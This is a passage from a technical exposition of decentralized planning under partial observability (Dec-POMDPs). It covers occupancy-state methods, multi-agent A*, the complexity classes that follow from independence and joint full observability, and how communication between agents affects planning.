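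These are worst-case results, and Koops points out that many practical problems have structure a planner can exploit. To exploit it, exact planners first turn the team's problem into a problem for one decision-maker.

### One planner for all the agents

Separate agents can't compute a joint belief while they act. But someone who plans for all of them in advance knows which decision rules they will follow, and can calculate how likely each combination of state and histories will be at each step. Dibangoye, Amato and colleagues, in *Optimally Solving Dec-POMDPs as Continuous-State MDPs*, call this distribution the occupancy state:

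η_t(s, h₁, h₂) = the probability that at step t the state is s and the agents' histories are h₁ and h₂, given the decision rules so far.

In Dec-Tiger, suppose both agents listen at the first step. The occupancy state then consists of eight probabilities:

| | Both hear left | Agent 1 left, agent 2 right | Agent 1 right, agent 2 left | Both hear right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiger on the left | 0.361 | 0.064 | 0.064 | 0.011 |
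| Tiger on the right | 0.011 | 0.064 | 0.064 | 0.361 |

The planner now chooses a decision rule for each agent, which here specifies one action after hearing "left" and one after hearing "right". If each agent opens the door on the side where it did not hear the tiger, both open the treasure door with probability 0.7225, both open the tiger's door with probability 0.0225, and they open different doors with probability 0.255. The expected reward is 0.7225 × 20 − 0.0225 × 50 − 0.255 × 100, or about −12.2, which is worse than the reward of −2 for listening again.

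Once the planner has chosen the rules, it can calculate the next occupancy state with certainty, because the probabilities already account for everything chance might do. The best value from step t onwards therefore satisfies the usual recursion for an MDP:

V_t(η) = max over pairs of rules (d₁, d₂) of [ R(η, d₁, d₂) + V_{t+1}(η′) ],

where R(η, d₁, d₂) is the expected reward at this step and η′ is the next occupancy state. Dibangoye and colleagues proved that the occupancy state contains everything the planner needs from the past. They also proved that the value function is the maximum of finitely many linear functions, as it is for beliefs in a finite-horizon POMDP, so algorithms for POMDPs can be adapted to teams.

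This conversion is not efficient, so it doesn't contradict the complexity theorem, which Bernstein and colleagues took as evidence that nobody can efficiently convert a Dec-MDP into a POMDP. After t steps of Dec-Tiger, the occupancy state can have 2 × 4ᵗ entries, and the number of decision rules grows even faster. Under joint full observability, the latest joint observation determines the state, so the planner could drop the state from the list. That would remove a factor of |S|, but the number of histories would still grow exponentially.

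Nayyar, Mahajan and Teneketzis (2013) developed a more general version in control theory, for teams that share some information while they act. Common information is what every agent knows and knows the others know, such as public observations and exchanged messages. They imagine a coordinator that has only this information. Because the coordinator doesn't know what each agent has seen privately, it gives each one a prescription, a rule that maps private information to actions. Its task is then a single-agent POMDP, with a belief over the state and every agent's private information. The team doesn't need an actual coordinator, because every agent can do the same calculation from the common information.

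The coordinator's problem depends on how much common information the agents have. If they share nothing except the plan, the coordinator's belief is the occupancy state. If they share observations one step late, each prescription only has to cover an agent's newest observation. If they share everything immediately, no private information remains, so a prescription is just an action and the coordinator is the pooled controller.

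### Searching through partial plans

The other main family of exact planners searches for a policy directly. Multi-agent A\*, which Szer, Charpillet and Zilberstein introduced in 2005, builds a joint policy from the first step onwards. It scores each partial policy by adding the expected reward of the steps already decided to an optimistic estimate for the rest, then extends the policy with the highest score. When the highest-scoring policy is complete, the search can stop, because the others score no higher even with optimistic estimates. The estimates come from giving the agents information they won't have, as in the known-state, pooled and one-step-late values.

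The original algorithm chooses actions for a whole step at once, for every agent and every history. In Dec-Tiger each agent has four possible histories after two observations, so the third step has 3⁸ = 6,561 combinations, and the fourth has 43 million. *Recursive Small-Step Multi-Agent A\* for Dec-POMDPs* (Koops, Jansen and colleagues, 2023) introduces an algorithm that chooses one action for one history of one agent at a time. The third step then becomes eight successive choices among three actions. If the estimates are good enough to keep the search from backtracking, it examines 24 partial policies instead of 6,561.

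They also use tighter estimates, computed by assuming that the agents share all their observations once, early on, and never again. Their solver uses the same algorithm on the shorter team problems that follow. If one of these takes too long, the solver can stop early and use the best score left in the queue, which is still optimistic and therefore safe to use as an estimate.

Finally, the solver merges histories that give an agent the same information about the state and about what the others have seen. An agent in Dec-Tiger that has only listened, t times so far, needs to remember how often it heard the tiger on each side, but not in what order, so its 2ᵗ histories reduce to t + 1 groups. Oliehoek, Whiteson and Spaan proved in 2009 that this merging loses no value. Without it, the solver ran out of its 16 GB of memory on Dec-Tiger at seven steps.

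Peralez and colleagues also decided for one agent at a time, but applied this to the occupancy state. Their planner chooses agent 1's rule, updates the distribution, and then chooses agent 2's, although both agents will act simultaneously. Each update then takes time polynomial in the size of the occupancy state and of the stored value function, whereas the worst case had been doubly exponential. But the plan has more stages, one for each agent at each step.

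### How far exact solvers get

To see whether joint full observability helps these solvers in practice, we need benchmarks with and without it. Recycling Robots has it. *Optimizing Memory-Bounded Controllers for Decentralized POMDPs* (2012) describes two robots that collect cans in an office. Either robot can pick up a small can alone, but a large can takes both at once. Each robot's battery is high or low, and each robot sees its own level but not its partner's. The state consists of the two battery levels, so the robots' observations together determine it.

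Dec-Tiger's noisy signals rule out joint full observability. Box Pushing and Mars Rovers, two larger benchmarks, lack it too. They have 100 and 256 states and fewer joint observations than that, so no mapping J can reach every state. The longest horizons in two comparisons are:

| Task | Joint full observability | Dibangoye and colleagues (2013), within 0.01 of the optimum | Koops and colleagues (2023), exact |
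|---|---|---|---|
| Recycling Robots | yes | 100 steps in 3 s | 1,500 steps in 113 s |
| Dec-Tiger | no | 10 steps in 66 s | 12 steps in 762 s |
| Mars Rovers | no | 10 steps in 63 s | 9 steps in 160 s |
| Box Pushing | no | 10 steps in 169 s | 5 steps in 6 s |

The results in the two columns come from different computers and have different guarantees. The 2013 solver might also have been able to go beyond horizon 10, since it used less than three minutes of its 1,000-second limit. The previous records for exact solutions were 6 steps on Dec-Tiger and 80 on Recycling Robots.

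The record for exact planning may be hard to extend. Al-Husseini, Kochenderfer and Wray (2026), in *A Semi-Decentralized Approach to Multiagent Control*, still describe the 2023 solver as the state of the art for exact planning, and build their own solver on it. They report results on Dec-Tiger for eight to ten steps, with both separate agents and a pooled controller. At ten steps, the plan for separate agents took 271 seconds to find and is worth 15.18, while the pooled plan took less than a second and is worth 60.51. Separating the agents therefore loses about 45 points and makes planning take several hundred times longer.

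Solvers can plan over longer horizons without a proof that the plan is near-optimal. Peralez and colleagues report a plan worth 170.91 for 100 steps of Dec-Tiger, with a limit of one hour on a single processor core. Their algorithm is guaranteed to come within ε of the optimum only if it runs indefinitely, so the team can achieve 170.91, but the optimum could be higher by an unknown amount. At ten steps, the algorithm's value matches the exact optimum, which is encouraging. Agreement between solvers is weaker evidence, because an older solver almost matches the new one at 100 steps, with 170.90, but reaches only 28.75 at 20 steps, where the new one reaches 30.37.

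Exact solvers scale more than a hundred times further on the jointly observable benchmark than on Dec-Tiger. Joint full observability can't explain this difference, because adding an idle observer to Dec-Tiger makes that task jointly fully observable too. The agents at the doors still have the same histories and the same best plan, and a solver has to search through the same choices to find it.

Koops and colleagues give a better explanation, which is that the number of merged histories in Recycling Robots stays constant however long the task is. A robot's latest reading tells it its own battery level exactly, and its earlier readings add nothing about its partner, because each battery depends only on its own robot's actions. Histories that end in the same reading, "high" or "low", are therefore equivalent. A rule assigns one of three actions to each reading, so a robot has only 3² = 9 rules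 to choose from at every step. The 2013 results fit this explanation, since the solver of Dibangoye and colleagues needed to keep only the latest step of each history in Recycling Robots, but up to three steps in Dec-Tiger.

Solutions also reach 2,000 steps on Hotel and Broadcast, two other benchmarks with a constant number of merged histories, although Broadcast needs tuned settings. By contrast, histories rarely merge in a firefighting task with three houses, where the 2023 solver ran out of memory at seven steps and its predecessor did better.

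Recycling Robots scales because each robot knows its own part of the state and neither can affect the other's part. These conditions are far stronger than joint full observability and close to those under which planning for separate agents is NP-complete rather than NEXP-complete.

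## Under what further conditions does the assumption make planning easier?

In Recycling Robots, the two robots affect each other only through the reward, when they lift a large can together. Two independence conditions generalize this situation. When they hold along with joint full observability, planning is NP-complete rather than NEXP-complete.

### Two kinds of independence

Suppose the state splits into one part per agent, s = (s₁, s₂). Transition independence means that each agent's part changes only through that agent's own actions:

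P(s, a₁, a₂, s′) = P₁(s₁, a₁, s′₁) × P₂(s₂, a₂, s′₂).

Observation independence means that each agent's observation depends only on its own part of the state and its own action:

O(s, a₁, a₂, s′, o₁, o₂) = O₁(s₁, a₁, s′₁, o₁) × O₂(s₂, a₂, s′₂, o₂).

The two robots that try to meet on a grid satisfy both conditions. Goldman and Zilberstein show that a change to the task can easily break either one. If the grid contains obstacles that a robot can push, two robots may push the same obstacle from opposite sides, and where each ends up depends on what the other did. If the robots carry flashlights, what one sees depends on whether the other has its light on.

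Neither condition restricts the reward. *Solving Transition Independent Decentralized Markov Decision Processes* (Becker, Zilberstein and colleagues, 2004) uses the example of NASA's rovers Spirit and Opportunity, which landed on opposite sides of Mars. Nothing one rover does can affect the other, but two samples of the same kind of rock are worth less than twice as much as one, so what each should collect depends on what the other collects. A shared reward like this is the interesting case, because if the reward were just the sum of a separate reward for each rover, the problem would split into one ordinary MDP per rover, and solving an MDP is P-complete.

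### Why an agent can forget its past

The first of three steps in Goldman and Zilberstein's result is that a Dec-MDP with both independences also has local full observability, so every agent knows its own part of the state for certain. Allen (2009), in *Agent Interactions in Decentralized Environments*, gives a shorter proof that needs only observation independence. Suppose robot 1 could receive the same reading o₁ on two different squares. Robot 2's reading depends only on its own situation, so some reading o₂ could accompany o₁ in both cases. The pair (o₁, o₂) could then occur in two different states, but J maps each pair to only one state, so robot 1's reading must identify its square.

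The robots whose cameras show only their partner's position have joint full observability without local full observability. Robot 1's reading depends on where robot 2 is, so their observations are not independent and they are not a counterexample.

The second step is that an agent's current local state can replace its whole history. An agent might use memory to work out its own situation or its partner's. But it can already see its own situation, and its history gives it no information about its partner's, because nothing the partner did could have affected what the agent saw. If h₁ and h₂ are the two agents' histories, then P(h₂ | h₁) = P(h₂).

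The proof starts at the last step and works backwards. There, agent 1 should choose the action a₁ that maximises

Σ over h₂ of P(h₂) × R(s₁, s₂, a₁, δ₂(h₂)),

where s₂ is the local state at the end of h₂. The history h₁ appears in this sum only through s₁, so two histories that end in the same local state have the same best action. The value of reaching the last step therefore doesn't depend on earlier history either, and the same argument applies to the step before, and so on back to the start. Goldman and Zilberstein proved the result for an agent whose partners also ignore their histories. Dibangoye, Amato and Doniec (2012), in *Scaling Up Decentralized MDPs Through Heuristic Search*, proved it whatever the partners do.

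A robot on its way to a meeting can thus ignore how it got to its square and how many of its moves failed. It still needs to know the current step, because its partner's likely position and the number of steps left both change over time. Its policy is a table with one action for each pair of local state and step.

The saving is very large. Take an agent with four local states, two actions and five steps, which makes an observation before each action. It has 4 + 16 + 64 + 256 + 1,024 = 1,364 possible histories, so it has 2¹³⁶⁴ policies, or more than 10⁴¹⁰. If it needs only the local state and the step, its table has 4 × 5 = 20 entries, and it has 2²⁰ policies, about a million. (Amato counts policies on the assumption that the first action comes before any observation. The comparison is then between 2³⁴¹ and 2¹⁷.)

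An event that affects both agents can make the history useful again. Suppose both rovers can see the weather, which changes at random, and a storm on Monday delays rover 2. If Tuesday is clear, rover 1 can infer that rover 2 is probably behind schedule only if it remembers the storm. This happens even though the rovers' observations together determine the state and neither rover affects the other. Goldman and Zilberstein exclude such cases by assuming that every change results from the agents' actions, apart from deterministic features such as a clock. Becker and colleagues' model allows both time and weather as shared features, but the local state is not enough when the weather changes at random. Random starting positions cause the same difficulty if they are correlated, so it matters that the Dec-POMDP has a known starting state.

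### What is still hard

The third step shows that the planning problem is in NP. Each agent's table is now polynomial in the size of the problem, so a computer can check a proposed joint policy in polynomial time. It calculates how likely each agent is to be in each of its local states at each step, multiplies the two agents' probabilities and adds up the expected rewards.

Planning for a Dec-MDP with both independences is also NP-hard, because it includes the one-step shared decision problem that Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis proved NP-complete. In that problem, two agents each see a random number and choose an action without knowing the other's number, and a table lists the cost of every combination of numbers and actions. The problem is hard even if one agent has only two actions and the other three. Becker and colleagues turn it into a Dec-MDP with both independences by giving each agent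 a starting state, one state for each number it might see, and a final state.

The game in which XOR must equal AND has joint full observability and both independences, because each agent's bit is its own part of the state and the bits are independent. Separate agents still score 0.75, while a pooled controller scores 1. The independence conditions make the best plan easier to find, but they don't remove the loss from having the agents act separately.

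Each agent's best policy depends on the other agent's policy. A natural method is to fix one agent's policy, find the best response for the other, then swap roles and repeat until neither can improve. With one policy fixed, the other agent's problem is an ordinary MDP, so each round is fast. But the process can stop at a pair of policies that neither agent can improve alone, even though a better pair exists.

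Becker and colleagues avoid this with the coverage-set algorithm. They represent the shared part of the reward as a list of bonuses and penalties, each of which applies if a particular event happens to each of the agents involved. For two agents, the team's value is

V₁(π₁) + V₂(π₂) + Σ over k of c_k × P(agent 1's event k | π₁) × P(agent 2's event k | π₂),

where V₁ and V₂ are the agents' individual rewards and c_k is the k-th bonus or penalty. The probabilities multiply because the agents are independent. All that matters to agent 1 about agent 2's policy is therefore one probability for each item on the list, however complicated that policy is.

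Suppose two rovers can both reach one shared site. A sample from it is worth 10, but two samples are worth only 15 together, so the team gets 10 for each sample and a penalty of 5 if both rovers collect one. Let x be the probability that rover 2 collects a sample there, and suppose rover 1's best options are these:

| Rover 1's plan | Value of its own data | Chance that it samples the shared site | Value with the expected penalty |
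|---|---|---|---|
| Go straight to the shared site | 10 | 1 | 10 − 5x |
| Visit a private site, then the shared site if time allows | 9 | 0.5 | 9 − 2.5x |
| Visit only private sites | 7 | 0 | 7 |

Each plan's value is a straight line in x. The algorithm first solves rover 1's problem at x = 0, where going straight to the shared site is best, and at x = 1, where visiting only private sites is best. The lines for those two plans cross at x = 0.6. Solving the problem there gives the plan in the middle row, which is worth 7.5, against 7 for the other two. Its line crosses theirs at x = 0.4 and x = 0.8. Solving at those points gives no better plan, and because the values are linear, no other plan can be better in between, so the algorithm stops. The three plans form the coverage set, which contains a best response to anything rover 2 might do.

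The algorithm then finds rover 2's best response to each plan in the set and keeps the best pair. If rover 2 has the same three options, the best pair sends one rover to the shared site and the other to private sites, for a total of 17. Alternating best responses could instead stop with both rovers on the middle plan, for a total of 9 + 9 − 5 × 0.25 = 16.75, because neither rover can improve that total by changing only its own plan.

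With more shared sites, the lines become planes and then surfaces in higher dimensions, and the number of crossing points can grow exponentially with the number of bonuses and penalties. Becker and colleagues tested the algorithm on 200 random problems with two rovers, each of which visited five sites in a fixed order and chose whether to collect data at each. They gave up on a problem if its coverage set grew beyond 600 policies:

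| Shared sites | Problems solved | Average size of the coverage set |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100% | 59 |
| 3 | 79% | 217 |
| 4 | 76% | 230 |

A rover's local problem had 50 states and two actions, so it had up to 2⁵⁰ (about 10¹⁵) policies. Checking every pair of policies would not have solved any of the 200 problems in the available time. The averages leave out the abandoned problems, so the typical coverage set for three or four shared sites is larger than the table shows.

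A later algorithm by Dibangoye, Amato and Doniec uses a smaller version of the occupancy state, with one entry for each state and none for the histories. It was orders of magnitude faster than earlier solvers on several benchmarks and handled problems with up to ten agents.

### Teams with one goal

Some of these problems are even easier. Goldman and Zilberstein consider teams that pay a cost for every action and receive a reward only if they end in a goal state, like robots that have to meet. Without the independence conditions, the problem remains NEXP-complete even with a goal, because the tiling reduction still works if a consistent tiling leads to a goal state.

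With joint full observability, independent transitions and observations, and a single goal, they show that the problem is P-complete if every action has the same cost, except waiting at the goal, which has none. If the robots can meet only at the lander, for example, each can find its quickest route there by solving its own MDP. A robot has no reason to stop partway, since no other reward is available.

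This argument for the shortest-route method assumes that each robot's quickest route is also the one most likely to get it there by the deadline, which isn't always true. Suppose the deadline is ten steps away, each step before a robot arrives costs 1, and the team earns 100 if both robots arrive. Robot 1 can take a safe route that uses all ten steps, or a shortcut that takes one step but leaves it permanently stuck half the time. The shortcut has a lower expected cost, 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 10 = 5.5. But if the other robot is certain to arrive, the safe route is worth 100 − 10 = 90 and the shortcut only 50 − 5.5 = 44.5.

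If there are several possible meeting places, the robots can find the best routes to each and choose the place with the highest value. This is optimal only if neither robot could ever gain by changing its destination on the way. A robot heading for the lander may slip and end up next to the space station, and then it might do better to go there, hoping its partner has slipped too. Goldman and Zilberstein state the exact condition that rules this out. When it holds, the problem is again P-complete.

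### A little interaction is enough to lose the saving

The rovers affect each other only through the reward. The opposite arrangement, in which each agent has its own reward but the agents can affect each other's states, is harder. *Complexity of Decentralized Control* (Allen and Zilberstein, 2009) proves that such problems are NEXP-complete, even with joint full observability. The proof changes the tiling reduction so that each agent's reward depends only on its own part of the state and its own action. The agents still have to agree on a tiling, because one agent's actions can change the other's state.

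Allen and Zilberstein then looked at two models with much weaker links between the agents. In event-driven models, an action by one agent can change how likely the other's action is to succeed, as when one robot can't finish a task until the other has prepared the ground. Apart from such links, the agents are independent. In models with state-dependent actions, one agent can affect the other only by changing which actions are available to it. They give the example of two people whose only connection is that they use the same rowboat to cross a stream. If one has taken it across, the other can't.

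Both models are NEXP-complete, even though each agent sees its own part of the state exactly and has its own additive reward. With local full observability, an agent doesn't need to remember the past to infer its own local state, but remembering can still help it learn about the other agent. If I find the rowboat gone, I learn something about the other person, and I learn more if I remember when I last saw it there.

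For the event-driven model, the result depends on the number of links. The tiling reduction needs the number of links to grow in proportion to the number of states. If it grows only logarithmically, which means about ten links for a thousand states, Allen and Zilberstein show that the problem is in NP, because the coverage-set algorithm also works for this model and its running time is exponential in the number of links.

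All the classes in the following table are for problems with joint full observability:

| How the agents affect each other | Complexity |
|---|---|
| Not at all | P-complete |
| Through the reward only | NP-complete |
| Through a few events (logarithmic in the number of states), with separate rewards | in NP |
| Through many events, with separate rewards | NEXP-complete |
| Through which actions are available, with separate rewards | NEXP-complete |
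| Through transitions and observations in general, with separate rewards | NEXP-complete |

These are worst-case results, and Allen and Zilberstein note that specialised methods have solved useful problems in some of the NEXP-complete models. Separate rewards can also save memory without changing the complexity class. Dibangoye, Buffet and Simonin show in *Structural Results for Cooperative Decentralized Control Models* that if the team's reward is a sum of one reward per agent, a planner can store its value function as vectors with one entry per state. In general, the vectors must also include entries for the other agents' histories, and the number of histories grows exponentially over time.

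### Independent agents without joint full observability

If both independences hold but the agents' sensors are noisy, the proof of local full observability fails. In that proof, if robot 1 could receive the same reading on two squares, J would have to map one pair of readings to two states, which is a contradiction. Without J there is no contradiction, so robot 1 may not know which square it is on. Its earlier readings then help it work this out.

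The other half of the argument still holds as long as the state consists only of the agents' own parts. Robot 1's history still contains no information about robot 2. If robot 2's policy is fixed, robot 1 therefore has an ordinary single-agent POMDP and can replace its history with a belief about its own position. An optimal policy in this class does depend on the whole sequence of observations, as Goldman and Zilberstein conjectured, but only through that belief. However, the number of beliefs an agent might reach can still grow exponentially with the horizon, so a policy may be too long to write down.

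Without joint full observability, planning under transition and observation independence is at least PSPACE-hard, because the problem contains every single-agent POMDP. Adding a second agent with one state, one action and one possible observation to any POMDP preserves both independences, and the best joint policy is the best policy for the original agent. Adding an idle observer turns any Dec-POMDP into a Dec-MDP, but that construction fails here because an observer that sees the first agent's part of the state violates observation independence. Joint full observability can therefore make a difference in this class, although it makes none in general.

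In 2004 Goldman and Zilberstein left open whether this class is easier than NEXP. A 2013 survey by Amato, Chowdhary and colleagues, *Decentralized Control of Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, appears to answer the question by listing networked distributed POMDPs (ND-POMDPs) as NEXP-complete. Nair and colleagues introduced this model in 2005 for sensor networks. It has both independences but not joint full observability, and its reward is a sum over groups of neighbouring agents. The survey gives no proof for that entry and cites none.

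The answer follows from the definitions and depends on whether the model includes a part of the world that no agent can change but that may influence all of them. ND-POMDPs can include such a part, called an "unaffected state", but Goldman and Zilberstein's model does not. *A Sufficient Statistic for Influence in Structured Multiagent Environments* (2019) gives the example of an intruder whose location affects what several sensors detect.

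Without a shared part, the problem is in PSPACE. Let x₁(t, s₁, a₁) be the probability that agent 1 is in local state s₁ and takes action a₁ at step t, and define x₂ in the same way. Because the agents are independent, the value of a joint policy is

V = Σ over t, s₁, s₂, a₁, a₂ of x₁(t, s₁, a₁) × x₂(t, s₂, a₂) × R(s₁, s₂, a₁, a₂).

If the reward also depends on the next state, R is the expected reward. As in the coverage-set algorithm, an agent's policy affects the team only through a short list of probabilities. A computer that is allowed to guess can work through agent 1's histories one branch at a time. It guesses an action for each history, adds that history's contribution to the table x₁, and discards the branch, which it never needs again. It does the same for agent 2, then calculates V from the two tables. This takes exponential time but only polynomial memory. By Savitch's theorem,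 any problem that can be solved in polynomial memory with guessing can also be solved in polynomial memory without it, so this problem is in PSPACE. Since it is also PSPACE-hard, it is PSPACE-complete, again for horizons shorter than the number of states.

The same method fails for Dec-POMDPs in general. A joint policy's value depends on which pairs of histories occur together, so the algorithm would have to store all of one agent's guesses while it worked through the other's.

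With a hidden shared part, the problem is NEXP-complete, as the survey states. The tiling construction that Bernstein and colleagues published in 2000 can be written as an ND-POMDP. The agents can't influence which squares they are shown or the hidden record of how the squares are related, so both can go into the unaffected state. The agents have no changing local states, so transition independence holds, and each agent's observation is a bit that it reads from the shared part. The reward depends on the record and on the two tiles, which the model allows if the two agents are neighbours. A planner for ND-POMDPs could therefore solve the tiling problem, so planning is NEXP-hard, and the general result for Dec-POMDPs shows that it is in NEXP.

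So for independent agents, the classes are:

| State | Joint full observability | Complexity |
|---|---|---|
| Only the agents' own parts | yes | NP-complete |
| Only the agents' own parts | no | PSPACE-complete |
| Also a hidden part that affects several agents | no | NEXP-complete |

NP and NEXP are known to differ, but nobody has proved that all three classes differ from one another. If they do, as most complexity theorists expect, joint full observability makes planning easier for agents that are otherwise independent.

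If each of the meeting robots has its own stretch of ground, the hidden loose sand there belongs to that robot's part of the state, and a robot that gets stuck learns nothing about its partner. If they cross the same ground, a robot that keeps slipping has reason to think its partner is slipping too, and should take that into account when it decides where to meet.

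## Can communication give each agent the full state?

The two robots crossing the same sand could radio each other their positions and where they slipped. A Dec-POMDP includes such a communication channel only if the modeller adds one. Otherwise, an agent can inform its partner only through ordinary actions whose effects the partner observes.

Messages can recover at most the value a team loses by having its observations split among the agents, because a team that shares everything still has only its sensors' combined readings. In the three-step Dec-Tiger, free messages raise the team's value from 5.19 to the pooled value of 13.02, but they can't raise it to the 38 the team would get if the agents observed the state. In the game where the XOR of the agents' answers must equal the AND of their inputs, free messages raise the value from 0.75 to the maximum of 1.

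### Free, instant messages

Pynadath and Tambe add a round of messages to every step. Each agent observes, sends a message, receives its teammates' messages and then acts. Messages arrive instantly and without errors, and every agent knows this. Pynadath and Tambe prove that if sending messages doesn't reduce the team's reward and an agent can send its whole observation, no plan beats broadcasting every observation at every step. Agents who have all the observations can imitate any plan that shares less, because they can work out which messages and actions it prescribes.

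Every agent now has the same information as the pooled controller, so the team faces the same planning problem. With joint full observability, this problem is a multiagent MDP, which is P-complete. Without that assumption, it is a multiagent POMDP, which is PSPACE-complete, and the robots can't use communication to find sand that neither of them can sense.

Free messages also change the effect of adding an idle observer. An observer that sees the state but can't send messages gives the team joint full observability and nothing else. If it can send messages for free, every agent learns the state at every step, and planning drops from PSPACE-complete to P-complete. Pynadath and Tambe therefore advise designers to consider adding sensor agents, but the advice depends on messages being free or nearly free.

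### Paying for each exchange

In Goldman and Zilberstein's model, each agent acts, observes, and then either sends a message or stays silent. Silence carries no penalty, but if either agent starts an exchange, both send a message and the team incurs one penalty. The planner works out in advance when each agent should communicate and how it should act.

Suppose each exchange of bits in the XOR game subtracts c from the team's score. Silent agents score 0.75, and agents who always exchange their bits score 1 − c. They can do better if agent 1 starts an exchange only when its bit is 1. If agent 1 stays silent, agent 2 can infer without an exchange that agent 1's bit is 0, so the AND is 0 and both choose 0. The team always wins but exchanges bits only half the time, so its expected score is 1 − c/2, which is better than never communicating whenever c is below 0.5.

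Goldman and Zilberstein prove that if the team has joint full observability and every message costs the same, no language is better than exchanging the agents' own observations. The two agents' observations together determine the state, so a richer message adds nothing useful, and a shorter one costs no less. An agent also never needs to send anything but its last observation, since earlier ones add no information about the current state. The result fails if message costs differ. If sending one coordinate costs a robot half as much as sending two, sending one may be better, and so may sending its distance from an agreed landmark.

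After an exchange, both agents know the state and know that the other knows it. The rest of the task is a new Dec-MDP with a known starting state and fewer steps, so they can forget everything that came before. An agent with two possible observations and ten steps normally needs a policy with 1,023 entries. If the team always exchanges after the fifth observation, the agent needs 31 entries for the first five steps and another 31 for each state the exchange might reveal. Two agents with two observations each can distinguish at most four states, so each agent needs at most 155 entries.

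The saving is larger if transitions and observations are also independent, because an agent can then forget its past between exchanges too. Goldman and Zilberstein write the agent's policy as a table with an entry for each combination of last shared state, current local state and time. The table should also include the time of the last exchange, because a robot that reported its position two steps ago is probably still close to it, while one that reported eight steps ago could be far away. Adding this time makes the table at most T times larger, so its size is still polynomial.

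### When the last observation is not enough

Suppose a victim is behind the left or the right door, with equal probability, and stays there. Rescuer 1 receives three signals about which door it is, one per step, each correct with probability 0.8. Rescuer 2 receives no signals but has to open a door after the third one. The rescuers can exchange messages once, just before Rescuer 2 opens a door.

If rescuer 1 sends only its last signal, rescuer 2 opens the right door with probability 0.8. If rescuer 1 sends all three, rescuer 2 can follow the majority, which is correct with probability 0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.896. For example, after "left, left, right", the last signal points right, but the victim is on the left with probability 0.8.

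Here rescuer 1 could send only its majority signal, since rescuer 2 has no evidence to combine with it. If both receive signals, each also has to send the strength of its evidence. If one rescuer hears "left" three times, its evidence makes the left door 64 times as likely as the right. If the other hears "right" twice and "left" once, its evidence makes the right door four times as likely as the left. Together the signals favour the left door by 16 to 1, but the two majorities alone would suggest a tie. So each rescuer has to send its history, or a belief that summarises it.

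The rescuers also can't forget the past after the exchange, because they have learned only a probability, not the state. They have to keep a joint belief and update it with later signals. A table indexed by the last shared state would instead need an entry for every belief the team might reach. A fixed penalty per message also becomes less realistic, because histories, unlike single observations, get longer over time.

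Even with a perfectly reliable sensor, an agent may need to remember past observations. *Decentralized Planning under Uncertainty for Teams of Communicating Agents* (Spaan, Gordon and Vlassis, 2006) describes two agents who must meet in "heaven", which is on the left or the right, and avoid "hell" on the other side. An agent can learn which side heaven is on by visiting a priest, but the visit carries a penalty. After the agent leaves the priest, its current observation no longer shows where heaven is, so it has to tell its partner what it remembers.

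If meeting in heaven earns a reward of 10, each visit subtracts 2 and each message subtracts 1, then the team ends up with 6 after two visits and 7 after one visit and a message. If the agents agree that a message means "right" and silence means "left", they halve the expected number of messages and raise the expected value to 7.5. In the model of Spaan and colleagues, a message arrives one step later as part of the partner's observation, and the optimisation determines its meaning.

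### Choosing when to speak

Agents in a Dec-MDP can all learn the state by exchanging their observations, but planning is still NEXP-complete when messages carry a penalty. Messages don't make planning harder because a message can be treated as an ordinary action that determines the partner's next observation. Goldman and Zilberstein convert a Dec-MDP with messages into one without them by adding a bit to the state that switches between steps for talking and steps for acting. Messages don't make planning easier either, because the penalty may be so large that the best policy never sends one, which leaves the original problem.

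That argument assumes a very large penalty for sending messages, but a tiny one is enough. In the tiling reduction of Bernstein and colleagues, no reward is ever positive, and the team's expected score can be zero only if a valid tiling exists. With any penalty for messages, a team that sometimes sends one has an expected score below zero. So an expected score of zero still requires agents that stay silent and have memorised a valid tiling.

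A nearly optimal plan is easier to find when the penalty for sending messages is small. The team can exchange observations at every step and follow the pooled plan, with a total message penalty of at most cT. No team can do better than the pooled value, so this plan is within cT of the optimum. With c = 0.001 and T = 50 steps, it loses at most 0.05. Joint full observability lets a planner find the pooled plan in polynomial time.

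With independent transitions and observations, the problem is NP-complete if the penalty for communicating can take any value. A computer can check a proposed pair of tables in polynomial time by tracking the probability of each combination of the last state the agents shared, when they shared it, and their current local states. The problem is NP-hard because it includes the case where the penalty is too high for communication to be worthwhile, which was already NP-hard.

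Planners can also fix how the agents act and optimise only the choice of when they communicate. Pynadath and Tambe tested this on two helicopters flying to the same destination, with an enemy radar somewhere on the route. The transport helicopter has to fly low, at half speed, until it knows that the radar is gone. Its armed escort destroys the radar and then decides whether to tell the transport, which incurs a penalty. The transport may also notice by itself that the radar has been destroyed. Since neither helicopter knows where the radar is until the escort reaches it, the task lacks joint full observability.

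They compared these rules in versions of the task that varied the price and the transport's chance of noticing:

- **Always tell.** This comes from joint intentions theory, in which a member who learns that the team has achieved a shared goal must make sure that everyone knows.
- **Never tell.**
- **STEAM**, an existing teamwork system. The escort speaks if the probability that the transport misses the event, times the cost of that happening, exceeds the price.
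- **The local test.** The escort calculates the team's expected reward with and without the message, over everything that could have happened and could still happen, and speaks if the message pays for itself.

| Rule | Average loss compared with the local test | Largest loss |
|---|---|---|
| Always tell | 0.161 | 1.000 |
| Never tell | 0.160 | 0.700 |
| STEAM (low cost of a missed event) | 0.063 | 0.587 |

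In any one version, STEAM has the escort either always speak or never speak. The local test also depends on how far the transport still has to go, so the escort may speak early in the flight despite a high penalty for speaking, and stay silent near the end. The test's running time grows exponentially with the horizon, although it took less than five seconds on this task.

The local test considers only whether to speak at the moment the escort learns the news. A search through all policies found plans that were better than the local test's by 0.011 on average and by 0.120 at most. When the transport is likely to notice the explosion, the best plan has the escort wait one step and watch. The escort then sends the message only if the transport is still flying slowly, because a transport that has sped up already knows.

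### Messages that arrive late

Some agents can't wait for messages. Oliehoek and Spaan's *Tree-based Solution Methods for Multiagent POMDPs with Delayed Communication* gives the example of protection devices in an electricity network, which must react to a cable fault before readings from elsewhere arrive. In their model, messages are free but arrive one step late, so an agent combines the previous step's shared information with its own newest observation, as in the one-step-late value for Dec-Tiger. Using both is never worse than waiting for the shared information, because an agent can always ignore its newest observation.

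The extra observation makes planning take more computation. A pooled controller in Dec-Tiger chooses among nine joint actions. With a one-step delay, each agent needs a rule that maps its newest observation to an action, and there are 9 × 9 = 81 pairs of these rules. Choosing the best pair is an NP-complete problem in general, and the planner has to solve it repeatedly. Oliehoek and Spaan's main contribution is a method that stores repeated parts of this calculation, which made their solver up to a thousand times faster.

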